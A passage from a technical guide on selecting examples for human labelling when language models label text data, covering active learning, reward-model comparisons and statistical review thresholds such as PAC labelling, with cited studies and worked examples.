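| Agreement over repeated runs | Text only | 5 to 10 or more | Misses errors that every run repeats; many ties | Models that reason before they label |
| Agreement over reworded prompts | Text only | 5 to 10 | A bad wording creates false doubt | Tasks where small changes in the instructions change the answer |
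| Agreement between different models | Text from two or more models | 1 per model | Shared errors look like consensus | Finding errors the labelling model makes with confidence |

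## Selecting examples to train a classifier or a reward model

All the signals compared so far estimate how likely the labelling model's label is to be wrong. A team that wants a student classifier has a different aim, which is to find the labels that will make the student more accurate on comments it has never seen. Active learning looks for them in a loop:

1. People label a small seed set, say 30 comments, and the team trains a first student on it.
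2. The student gives every unlabelled comment a selection score, such as the entropy of its label probabilities.
3. An algorithm uses the scores to choose a batch of, say, 50 comments.
4. People label the batch.
5. The team retrains the student on all the human labels so far, usually from scratch, and goes back to step 2. It stops when the budget runs out or when accuracy on a separate test set levels off.

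The seed set needs examples of every label. If 10% of the comments are hateful, a random sample of 30 will contain only about three hateful ones. The team can instead draw 15 comments that the labelling model marked as hateful and 15 that it marked as harmless, and have people check all 30. But the test set has to be a random sample, because accuracy on specially chosen comments is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

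### The labelling model's errors and the student's needs

The comments that the labelling model is likely to get wrong are not necessarily the ones whose labels would most improve the student, because a comment can be hard for one model and easy for the other.

| | Student uncertain | Student confident |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model uncertain | A human label may improve both the dataset and the student | A human label may correct the dataset but probably teaches the student little |
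| Labelling model confident | The labelling model's own label is probably good enough to train on | Little reason to pay for a human label, unless the two models disagree |

The value of a human label also depends on what else the student trains on. If it trains only on human labels, every new one adds an example. If it already trains on the labelling model's labels for all 10,000 comments, a human label changes the training data only where it differs from the model's. Its expected value is then roughly

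$$V(x) \approx P(\hat{y} \text{ is wrong} \mid x) \times \Delta(x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the labelling model's label for comment $x$ and $\Delta(x)$ is how much the student would improve if a person corrected it. Suppose one comment has a 40% chance of a wrong label, and correcting it would fix the student's predictions on two other comments. Another has only a 10% chance of a wrong label but contains a slang word that confuses the student in 50 others. The expected gains are 0.8 and 5 comments, yet a ranking by label probability sends the first comment to a person before the second. Nobody can calculate $\Delta(x)$ directly, so selection methods use substitutes, most often the student's own uncertainty.

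Disagreement between the labelling model and the student trained on its labels is also useful. *Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a loop where five small language models replace the human labellers. A further model, trained on only 50 labelled examples, combines their probabilities and repeated answers into one label. If the previous round's student predicts a different label, the loop gives that example less weight in training. The loop uses the previous round's student because one that has already trained on a wrong label may repeat it. On four text datasets, students trained this way did about as well as students trained on human labels.

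A team with a budget for human labels could send these disagreements to people instead of giving them less weight. This works best if the student has learned from human labels, since a student trained on the labelling model's labels tends to copy that model's errors.

### Near-duplicates, outliers and diverse batches

If the algorithm chooses a batch by uncertainty alone, most of the batch can be near-copies of one ambiguous joke, because it chooses all 50 comments before the student has learned from any of them. Deleting near-copies beforehand removes the worst cases but misses comments that share few words yet are hard for the same reason.

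Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built an artificial dataset on which uncertainty sampling did worse than every other method they tried, including random selection. The dataset had 60 easy items that differed from each other in many ways and 40 hard ones that were all hard in the same way. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard items, so the model learned too little about the easy ones.

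Uncertainty sampling also picks outliers, the isolated borderline texts that Settles described. A large collection has many of them, and each can stay near the front of the queue until somebody labels it.

Diversity methods try to spread the batch over the collection. Core-Set, which Sener and Savarese introduced in 2018, ignores the student's label probabilities and uses only distances. It repeatedly picks the comment with the largest

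$$s(x) = \min_{x' \in S} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers with which the student represents the comment internally, and $S$ contains every comment already labelled or chosen. For a simple case, imagine comments as points on a line, with a labelled one at 0 and unlabelled ones at 1, 2, 9 and 10. Core-Set picks 10 first. The comment at 9 is now only 1 away from a chosen one, so the next pick is 2. This avoids near-duplicates but makes outliers more of a problem, because a comment at 30 would have been the first choice.

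BADGE, from Ash and colleagues (2020), combines uncertainty with diversity. It treats the student's most probable label $\hat{y}$ as correct and calculates the gradient, which describes how training on that comment would change the student's final layer. For each label $c$ with probability $p_c$, the gradient is

$$g_c(x) = \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}\{c = \hat{y}\}\right)\phi(x)$$

With two labels, the gradient's length is proportional to $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, so a comment with a top probability of 0.55 has a gradient nine times as long as a similar comment at 0.95. BADGE draws comments at random, favouring those whose gradients are far from those of the comments already drawn. Two versions of the joke have nearly the same gradient, so once one is drawn, the other has almost no chance of being drawn too. An uncertain outlier can still be drawn, because its gradient is long and unlike the rest.

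### The TikTok study

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested these methods on German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. They used Llama 3.3 70B to select the 25,974 comments that concerned immigration from a set of 277,902. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, then labelled each of these as anti-immigrant or not. Like the human annotators, both models answered whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

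Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments. The 1,200 comments with three to six judgements each formed the test set. The other 3,800 had one judgement each, and the selection methods chose only from these, not from the full 25,974. Each run began with 30 comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, reaching 530. Hakimi and colleagues repeated every run ten times for each of four student classifiers, three German and one multilingual.

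They compared random selection with entropy, Core-Set, BADGE and BALD. BALD runs the student several times (here ten) with random parts switched off and measures how far the predictions disagree:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} H(p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction in run $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction and $H$ is entropy. If all ten runs give 0.5, the score is 0, because the student is consistently unsure, perhaps about a comment on which people would also split. If five runs give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.71 bits.

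None of the four methods reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. Entropy came closest, with the best F1 averaged over the rounds in 11 of 12 combinations of student and label source, but its lead was very small. With human labels it averaged 0.658, against 0.647 for random selection. Such a consistent lead may be real, but it is too small to detect in a single project, because with 1,000 test comments and 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by more than a percentage point. BADGE did better than Core-Set.

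The source and number of labels mattered much more. The table gives the range of final macro F1 scores across the four students. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen at random | 530 | $44 | 0.677–0.702 |
| Human, chosen by entropy | 530 | $44 | 0.703–0.714 |
| Human, whole pool | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
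| GPT-5.2, chosen by entropy | 530 | $0.57 | 0.677–0.720 |
| GPT-5.2, whole pool | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, all except test comments | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |
| Qwen3.5, all except test comments | about 24,700 | about $73 on rented hardware | 0.724–0.748 |

For three of the four students, about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels gave a better result than all 3,800 human ones. The exception, german-bert, scored 0.718 with the GPT-5.2 labels and 0.740 with the human ones.

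The $44 estimate is somewhat too high because it divides the total cost by the number of comments, and the test comments had several judgements each. Dividing by the roughly 8,150 individual judgements instead gives about $27 for 530 single judgements. The comparison hardly changes, since about the same amount still buys nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2. Either way, the team also has to pay people to label the test set.

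The human training labels were also fairly noisy, since each came from one crowdworker and crowdworkers agreed only moderately. The test labels were majority votes, and GPT-5.2 matched them on 84.4% of the test comments. The result is therefore good evidence against buying single crowd judgements for this task, but weaker evidence against buying careful expert ones.

A clear drawback of labels from language models was that students trained on them made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Among students trained on all 3,800 human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11–30% for students trained on the large GPT-5.2 set and 21–39% for those trained on the large Qwen3.5 set. These are the student classifiers' confidences, not how sure GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5 was of its labels. The number of training labels also differed, and training on more examples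 may by itself make a student more confident.

If the team uses a student to sort new comments and sends everything below 0.90 to a person, then out of 1,000 errors, 20 to 140 would escape review if the student was trained on human labels, and 210 to 390 if it was trained on Qwen3.5 labels.

The filtering limits what the study shows about selection. People judged about 23% of the comments in the pool anti-immigrant, so a random 530 already contained about 120 examples. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 (2%) of the full 277,902 comments anti-immigrant, so a random 530 of those would have contained about 11. Lewis and Gale invented uncertainty sampling for topics too rare for a random sample to catch, and Llama's filter had already solved that problem. Hakimi and colleagues had also enriched the sample for human labelling with comments that GPT-5.2 called anti-immigrant. A team can copy this approach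 by using the labelling model to build a pool with a reasonable share of each label, then sampling at random from it.

### Where selection has helped

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), Google's advertising team reported a much larger gain on detecting clickbait, which made up fewer than 1% of the ads. A language model first labels each ad "clickbait" or "benign", and an algorithm clusters the two groups separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the algorithm finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the collection. The method needs only labels and a measure of similarity, so it also works with models that return no token probabilities.

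The team fine-tuned two small Gemini models on two tasks and measured the models' agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Training the 3.25-billion-parameter model on about 400 expert labels instead of about 100,000 crowd labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task. On the harder task, about 250 expert labels raised it from 0.23 to 0.38. The 1.8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on either task.

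It is unclear how much of this gain came from selection. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.8, while the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. About 40% of the ads in the expert sets were positives, compared with about 5% in the crowd sets. The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert training ads, so the results apply mainly to confusing ads. Krause and Chang did not train a model on expert labels for randomly chosen ads. A purely random sample would have been a weak comparison, since 400 ads would contain at most about four positives. However, a random draw from the ads the model had labelled clickbait and benign would have shown how much the search for confusing pairs added.

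Some data-labelling tools also select examples for their users. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write labelling rules without code. The system then shows them the texts on which the model is least confident and the rules conflict most, and a language model suggests corrections to the labels and rules. Users reached the same or better accuracy in much less time than with two established labelling tools or GPT-3.5 labels, but the comparison covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much selection contributed.

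Practitioners view active learning more favorably than the results of controlled comparisons would suggest. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work with language data, 63 of whom had used active learning. It examined 33 projects since 2020 that involved human annotators. Most trained small models such as BERT, and uncertainty sampling was by far the most common method. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and active learning effective in 67%, and respondents from 28 of the 33 projects would use it again.

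These figures probably make active learning look better than it is, because Romberg and colleagues emailed their invitations to 601 people who had published on the subject, and because a project can succeed even if selection contributed nothing. Respondents who found active learning less effective blamed a lack of suitable tools (24%), the effort of setting it up (21%) and poor model performance (21%). Another 15% mentioned that the chosen data depended on the model that chose them. This matters for a team that expects to replace its classifier, since examples that were informative for the old one may be an odd training set for the new one. More than half of the respondents would accept waiting a day for retraining between rounds.

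Selection is most worth trying when the label of interest is rare, expert time is expensive and the collection is unfiltered. A team can check whether it helps by having people label one selected batch and one random batch of the same size, then training a student model on each. If the difference between the students is too small to see, the random batch is the better choice, because the team can reuse it for other models and for measuring accuracy.

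### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

People often judge language models by comparing two answers to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The usual way to turn two scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

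where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If they are 1.2 and 0.8, the probability that people prefer A is 0.60. If they are 2.0 and −1.0, it is 0.95. Uncertainty sampling sends the first pair to a person before the second because its probability is closer to 0.5.

This score reflects the uncertainty of the reward model, which is the student here. The team can get a separate score from a labelling model by asking it which answer is better and reading the probabilities of "A" and "B". As with letter codes, the team should ask with the answers in both orders and average each answer's probability.

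*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested several selection methods on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each method selected 4,096 comparisons, one at a time, by drawing 16 at random and picking the one with the best score. One method used the predicted preference, as above. Two others trained several reward models, and one of these two chose the comparisons on which the models' predictions varied most. None of the methods significantly beat random selection.

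The predicted preferences were well calibrated, so poor calibration was not the cause. Gleave and Irving suspected that people disagreed on many of the comparisons near 0.5, so a single human answer carried little information. Disagreement among several reward models was a weak predictor of their errors, although it should avoid this problem. When Gleave and Irving trained new models on labels generated by another reward model, whose exact probabilities they knew, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the models were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model. *RewardUQ* (2026) also finds that the starting model matters, and suggests that most earlier work would have got better uncertainty estimates by starting from models already tuned for reward modelling.

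Later work by Zhao and Jun had more success with human preferences. Their method estimates the difference between two answers' scores, along with a margin of error, and ranks comparisons by

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 with a margin of 1.5. The true difference probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the better answer is clear, and the score is −0.5. Another pair has a difference of 0.3 with a margin of 0.6. Its range, −0.3 to 0.9, includes zero, so either answer could be better, and the score is 0.3. The method picks the second pair even though its margin is smaller.

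Zhao and Jun tested this on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, choosing 50 comparisons at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling and three other methods. Uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but nearly caught up as more labels were added. They trained only a simple final layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes the margin of error easier to calculate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work when the reward model is a deep network.

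Nearly tied pairs are not always the best ones to judge. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways of choosing two of the answers for a language model to judge. They used the resulting preferences both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly. The table shows the improvement over the starting model.

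| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer wins | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be good (two methods) | +0.016 and +0.023 | +0.230 and +0.224 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (two methods) | +0.127 and +0.120 | +0.312 and +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted difference did better than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clearly better answer next to a clearly worse one gives a cleaner training signal than two strong answers. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about as well as random selection for the reward model.

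The pairs with the largest differences are probably the easiest for a language model to judge correctly, and a language model supplied all the labels in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that people should judge those pairs. It would be sensible to train on the model's judgements of them and have people judge closer pairs that matter to the application.

Choosing pairs with a large difference in implied reward did not help in every setting. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between answers that the models wrote during training. Their method selected the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, whether the judges were small reward models or models from the GPT-5 family, and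 each round took about 20 times as long. One likely reason this result differs from the earlier one is that answers from a single model vary less in quality than answers from 30 models. Selection did keep Gemma 2B, a weaker model, from losing much of its general ability in some training runs. The study tested only one selection method and used no human judges.

The gain from active selection can also disappear when humans provide the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks, where the judge compares two recorded movements. With artificial labels that always favoured the movement with the higher reward, the active version of the proposed method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks. With labels from many crowdworkers, none of the methods did better with active selection than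 with random selection.

A team collecting human preferences should therefore start with random comparisons and test active selection before relying on it. If people agree with a language model on a random sample of the pairs it judges confidently, the team can leave out the rest of those pairs.

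## Setting a review threshold that keeps a dataset accurate

A student classifier can learn from a dataset with some wrong labels, but a team that publishes the dataset or acts on individual labels may need a firm limit on the share that are wrong, such as 5%. The team then has to work out how far up the ranking people must review to meet that limit.

### Why a fixed cutoff gives no guarantee

A common rule is to review every label that scores below 0.9. The errors that remain depend on how many labels score above 0.9 and how many of those are wrong, and the rule accounts for neither. Candès and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's stated confidence on three tasks: labeling the political leaning of news articles, whether headlines treat global warming as a serious concern, and whether texts contain misinformation. The last column shows the errors divided by the share of labels that GPT-4o supplied.

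| Task | Labels from GPT-4o | Wrong in the whole dataset | Wrong among GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 17.8% | 3.0% | 17% |
| Global warming | 62.5% | 10.1% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 50.4% | 7.1% | 14% |

On every task, about one in six of these labels was wrong, even though GPT-4o was at least 90% sure of them. The political dataset met a 5% error limit only because so few labels scored above the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.95 kept the error at 1.1% or lower on all three tasks, but people then had to label 75% to 97% of the texts.

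Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found the same problem when language models judged which of two answers people would prefer. They accepted GPT-4's choice whenever its confidence was at least as high as the rate of agreement with people they wanted. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, this rule reached 90% agreement on Reddit summaries in 42% of splits, and 85% agreement on chatbot answers in 0.1% of splits.

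Using human labels to choose the cutoff helps, but the team needs to keep the observed error rate below the limit by some margin. Jung and colleagues also tried using no margin, taking the lowest cutoff at which GPT-4's error on 500 human-labelled examples was below the limit. This met the target in 48% of runs on the summaries and 54% on the chatbot answers, because at a borderline cutoff a sample is about as likely to understate the error as to overstate it.

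### How PAC labelling sets the threshold

A team using probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling, the procedure by Candès and colleagues, chooses the largest share of wrong labels it will accept, $\epsilon$, and the risk it will accept of exceeding that share, $\alpha$. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of labels are wrong, it sets both to 0.05.

1. The labelling model labels all $n$ comments and gives each an uncertainty $U_i$, such as 1 minus the label probability.
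2. The team draws $m$ comments at random from the whole collection, and people label them.
3. For each threshold $u$, the team counts the sampled comments that have a wrong label and an uncertainty of at most $u$. It uses this count to calculate an upper bound on the error in the whole dataset.
4. The team starts with the most confident labels and raises the threshold until the bound first exceeds $\epsilon$.
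5. People label every comment at or above that threshold. The model's labels stay on the rest, apart from sampled comments, which can take their human labels.

The error that would remain if the model kept its labels up to threshold $u$ is

$$L^u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq \hat{Y}_i\}\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}$$

where $Y_i$ is the human label and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's. If $\hat{p}_u$ is the same share in the sample, a simple upper bound with 95% assurance is

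$$\hat{L}^u = \hat{p}_u + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_u(1-\hat{p}_u)}{m}}$$

Suppose the team has 10,000 comments, the labelling model gets 85% of them right, and people label a random sample of 500. The sample then contains about 75 wrong labels. For simplicity, the team tests only four cutoffs:

| The model keeps labels with a probability of | Share of comments | Sampled errors among them | Estimated error in the dataset | Upper bound |
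|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.99 | 45% | 8 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| at least 0.97 | 60% | 15 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| at least 0.95 | 65% | 20 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| any value | 100% | 75 | 15.0% | 17.6% |

The 0.97 cutoff passes, but the 0.95 cutoff fails even though its estimate is below 5%. People therefore label the 4,000 comments below 0.97. They have already labelled about 200 of these for the sample, so they supply about 4,300 labels in total.

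The theorem is short. If $\tilde{Y}_i$ is the final label of comment $i$, then

$$P\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq \tilde{Y}_i\} \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

as long as the bound at each threshold is valid with probability $1-\alpha$. The only randomness is in the procedure's own draw of the sample. Candès and colleagues treat the comments and their human labels as fixed, and they assume nothing about the model's accuracy or the quality of its scores.

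### Why each threshold needs only its own bound

Testing many thresholds on one sample would normally need a correction, because with enough tests one may pass by luck. If the team tested 100 thresholds and divided the 5% risk equally among them, the margin would double. A threshold with fifteen sampled errors would then have a bound of 5.5% and fail.

PAC labelling avoids this because the number of wrong labels can only grow as the team keeps more of the model's labels. Let $u^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the true error exceeds 5%. The dataset determines $u^*$, regardless of which comments the team samples. Every threshold below $u^*$ is safe, so the team can end up with too many errors only if the bound at $u^*$ is 5% or less when the true error there is higher. A valid bound fails in this way at most 5% of the time. A wrongly low bound at a higher threshold adds no risk, because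 the team reaches that threshold only if the bound at $u^*$ was also 5% or less.

### Results and the size of the sample

Candès and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each text task, with a 5% error limit and 95% assurance. The error column shows the level that 95% of runs did not exceed.

| Task | Texts people did not have to label | Error | Error with GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 13.8% | 4.1% | 37.7% |
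| Global warming | 28.1% | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.1% | 3.8% | 18.6% |

The results met the limit, but people still had to label 72% to 86% of the texts. On political leaning, the fixed cutoff of 0.9 would also have met the limit and saved slightly more work, though nobody could have known this without human labels.

GPT-4o's scores are probably a larger obstacle than its accuracy. Candès and colleagues also applied the procedure to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using the label probabilities of an image classifier. The classifier was wrong on 21.7% of the images, slightly more often than GPT-4o was on misinformation, but people had to label only 40% of the dataset.

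The choice of bound matters when errors are rare. The formula above uses a bell-curve approximation, which gives a bound of 0% if the sample has no errors. The exact binomial bound is the highest error rate at which a sample would have this few errors at least 5% of the time. For a sample of 500, it is 0.6% with no errors and 4.6% with 15. If the limit is 5%, such a sample can pass with up to 18 errors under the approximation, but only 16 under the exact bound. The exact bound is the better choice for a plain random sample, since standard statistics packages can compute it. For their main results, Candès and colleagues used a more elaborate bound that is valid at any sample size and also works when humans are more likely to label some comments than others.

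A larger sample narrows the margin, so the model can keep more of its labels, but it also takes more human work. The next table uses the exact bound and assumes 10,000 comments, a labelling model with 85% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, and the same bell curves as before.

| Sample size | Most sampled errors that pass | Human labels in total, including the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 (2.0%) | about 6,200 |
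| 500 | 16 (3.2%) | about 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | about 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 83 (4.2%) | about 5,300 |

A sample of 200 is a false economy here, while anything from 500 to 2,000 costs about the same.

A team that can pay for only 1,000 judgements can't reach a 5% limit with this model, but it can fix the cutoff first and report the resulting bound on the error rate. Suppose it uses 500 judgements on a random sample and 500 on the comments with the lowest scores. If 60 of the sampled comments have wrong labels and fall outside that low-scoring group, the team can say with 95% confidence that less than 15% of the final labels are wrong.

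### Adding a second model

PAC labelling in its basic form treats the model's labels as free. This is nearly true for a one-word label, but a model that reasons first may write thousands of tokens for each example. Zeng and colleagues include this cost in HyPAC, which divides the work among a fast model, a reasoning model and people. It uses two thresholds on the uncertainty $U(x)$:

$$\text{source of the label} = \begin{cases} \text{fast model} & \text{if } U(x) \le u_1 \\ \text{reasoning model} & \text{if } u_1 < U(x) \le u_2 \\ \text{person} & \text{if } U(x) > u_2 \end{cases}$$

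To set the thresholds, both models answer a calibration set of questions. Each question also has a fixed chance of going to a person, which was 90% in the experiments. For each pair of thresholds in a grid, HyPAC then computes the average cost per question and an upper bound on the error. It discards every pair whose error bound exceeds the limit and picks the cheapest of the rest.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with two versions of Qwen3 4B and a 5% limit. The table shows how much using the token score reduced the cost compared with having people answer everything.

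| Task | Better of the two models, plus people | Both models, plus people |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 48.97% | 49.40% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 70.85% | 78.51% |
| MATH-L5 (harder maths) | 62.98% | 72.55% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 45.39% | 46.10% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.26% | 86.48% |

Using both models saved 8 to 11 percentage points more on maths and programming, and almost nothing extra on exam questions and logic puzzles. These figures assume that a human answer costs as much as 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer. At that price, a fast answer of 1,000 tokens would cost 3% as much as a human answer, and a reasoned answer of 8,000 tokens would cost 24% as much. Actual prices can be quite different. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, a human label cost about 77 times as much as one from GPT-5.2. At such prices the cost of reasoning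 hardly matters, and a reasoning model is worth using if it reduces the number of comments people have to label. A team should therefore calculate the savings with its own prices.

HyPAC guarantees, with 95% probability, that its thresholds keep the error rate at 5% or less on new examples from the same source. The proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. This is plausible for maths, but a team labelling comments should check the assumption in its pilot.

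Having two thresholds also weakens the argument for testing each pair with only its own bound. A mistaken pass can let in too many errors at any point along a whole line of borderline pairs, rather than at the single borderline value that one threshold has. The average error on MATH-500 was 4.00%, with a standard deviation of 1.71 points, so a fair number of runs probably exceeded 5% on their test questions. Small test sets explain part of this variation. A cautious team can choose the pair with one random sample and then compute the bound for that pair alone on a second sample.

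Candès and colleagues combine models in another way. They train a router on a small human-labelled set to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article. At the same time, they train a second model to produce new uncertainty scores. PAC labelling then sets the threshold as before. On political leaning, people could skip labelling 41.6% of the articles, compared with 13.8% using GPT-4o alone and 8.4% using Claude alone. The error stayed below 5%. Some of the gain probably came from the new scores, since neither model's stated confidence helped much on this task.

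### Limits on the model's own labels

PAC labelling averages the error over the whole dataset and counts every human label as correct. In the worked example, the model provides 60% of the labels and an estimated 3% of the dataset is wrong, so about 5% of the model's labels are wrong. If the dataset's error rate reached the 5% limit, more than 8% of the model's labels would be wrong. This average suits someone who uses the whole dataset, but someone who uses only the model's labels, for instance to judge whether the model can work without review, needs a limit on the error rate among those labels.

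*Trust or Escalate* provides one. Jung and colleagues let a model judge only the items on which its confidence reaches a cutoff $\lambda$, and limit how often it disagrees with the majority of human annotators on those items. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P\left(\text{model agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The exact binomial bound uses only the human-labelled items above the cutoff. The search starts with a very strict cutoff, such as 0.999, lowers it step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds $\alpha$. The strictest cutoff must leave enough of these items to test. For a 5% limit with 95% assurance, that means at least 59 items even if the model labelled all of them correctly, because with 58 the bound is still above 5%.

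To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the model several examples of one annotator's choices and read the probability of each answer. They repeat this for up to five annotators and use the winning answer's average probability as the score. On one set of chatbot answers, this method raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 for the plain probability to 0.72. Most of that gain came from varying the prompt, since examples with randomly assigned choices already gave 0.71. On the Reddit summaries, examples with random choices gave almost no gain.

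When a small model's confidence in its judgement falls below a cutoff, the item goes to a larger model. Each model has its own cutoff, and items that fall below the last model's cutoff are left out. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, set $\delta$ to 0.1 and calibrated on 500 items. On summaries, the models reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of the items. On chatbot answers, they reached 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs and judged 63.2% of the items, with GPT-4 supplying only 17.5% of those judgements. People agreed with each other less on the items that the models left out.

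Jung and colleagues assume that agreement generally rises with confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't always true, whether confidence is measured by GPT-4's plain probabilities or by the averaged ones. Jin, Tao and colleagues train a small neural network to give higher scores to judgements that match people's than to those that don't, and report that using these scores meets the target more often.

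The objection matters more for the amount of work saved than for the guarantee. If the team fixes its list of cutoffs in advance and stops at the first failure, it can accept a cutoff whose true error is too high only if the first such cutoff on the list passes its test. With a valid bound, the probability of this is at most $\delta$, whether or not agreement rises steadily. But a cluster of confident mistakes at the top of the ranking can make the first test fail, and people then have to judge everything.

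*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also limits the errors among the model's labels, but only on average. Its method, Conformal Labeling, accepts a set of labels and keeps the expected share of wrong ones at or below $\alpha$. People or a stronger model can label the remaining examples, or the team can leave them out.

The method compares each new label with labels that people have found to be wrong. If a new label is more certain than nearly all of the known errors, it is probably right. Suppose people have labelled $n$ examples, $m$ others await a decision, and the team considers accepting the $j$ most certain of them. If $k$ of the known errors are at least that certain, then, leaving aside the random breaking of ties, the method accepts the largest $j$ for which

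$$\frac{m}{j} \cdot \frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The left side estimates the share of accepted labels that are wrong. In the worked example, 9,500 comments are left after the sample of 500. Accepting the most certain 60% (5,700 comments) with $k = 15$ gives an estimate of 5.3%, which is slightly too high. Accepting the most certain 45% with $k = 8$ gives 4.0%.

The same sample can therefore pass under one method and fail under another. For comparison, the table sets every limit at 5% and the assurance at 95% for methods that have one. It uses the bell-curve formula for PAC labelling and the exact bound for *Trust or Escalate*.

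| Method | Labels the limit covers | Strength of the guarantee | Model keeps 45% | Model keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | All final labels, including people's | Holds with 95% probability | 2.5%, passes | 4.3%, passes |
| Conformal Labeling | The labels the model keeps | Holds on average over many runs | 4.0%, passes | 5.3%, fails |
| *Trust or Escalate* | The labels the model keeps | Holds with 95% probability | 6.3%, fails | 7.6%, fails |

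An average guarantee limits the error across many runs, but a team labels its dataset only once, and that run can exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 32B on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters and a 10% error limit. With 1,000 human-labelled questions, the method accepted 72% of the labels, and the average error among them was 10.0%. But 48% of runs went over the limit, and one run in ten had an error above about 11.4%. With only 100 human-labelled questions, that figure rose to 13.9%. An average guarantee is acceptable if an error of 11% is nearly as good as 10%. A team that has promised a client at most 10% should use a method whose guarantee holds with high probability.

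### What the guarantees depend on

As in the pilot, the human-labelled sample has to be random, so the team can't use comments that people happened to review earlier. The team also has to fix the model, the prompt and the scores before it looks at the labels. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest sampled errors, the bound for that prompt is probably too low, and the team needs a fresh sample. The same applies to multicalibration or any other correction fitted on human labels.

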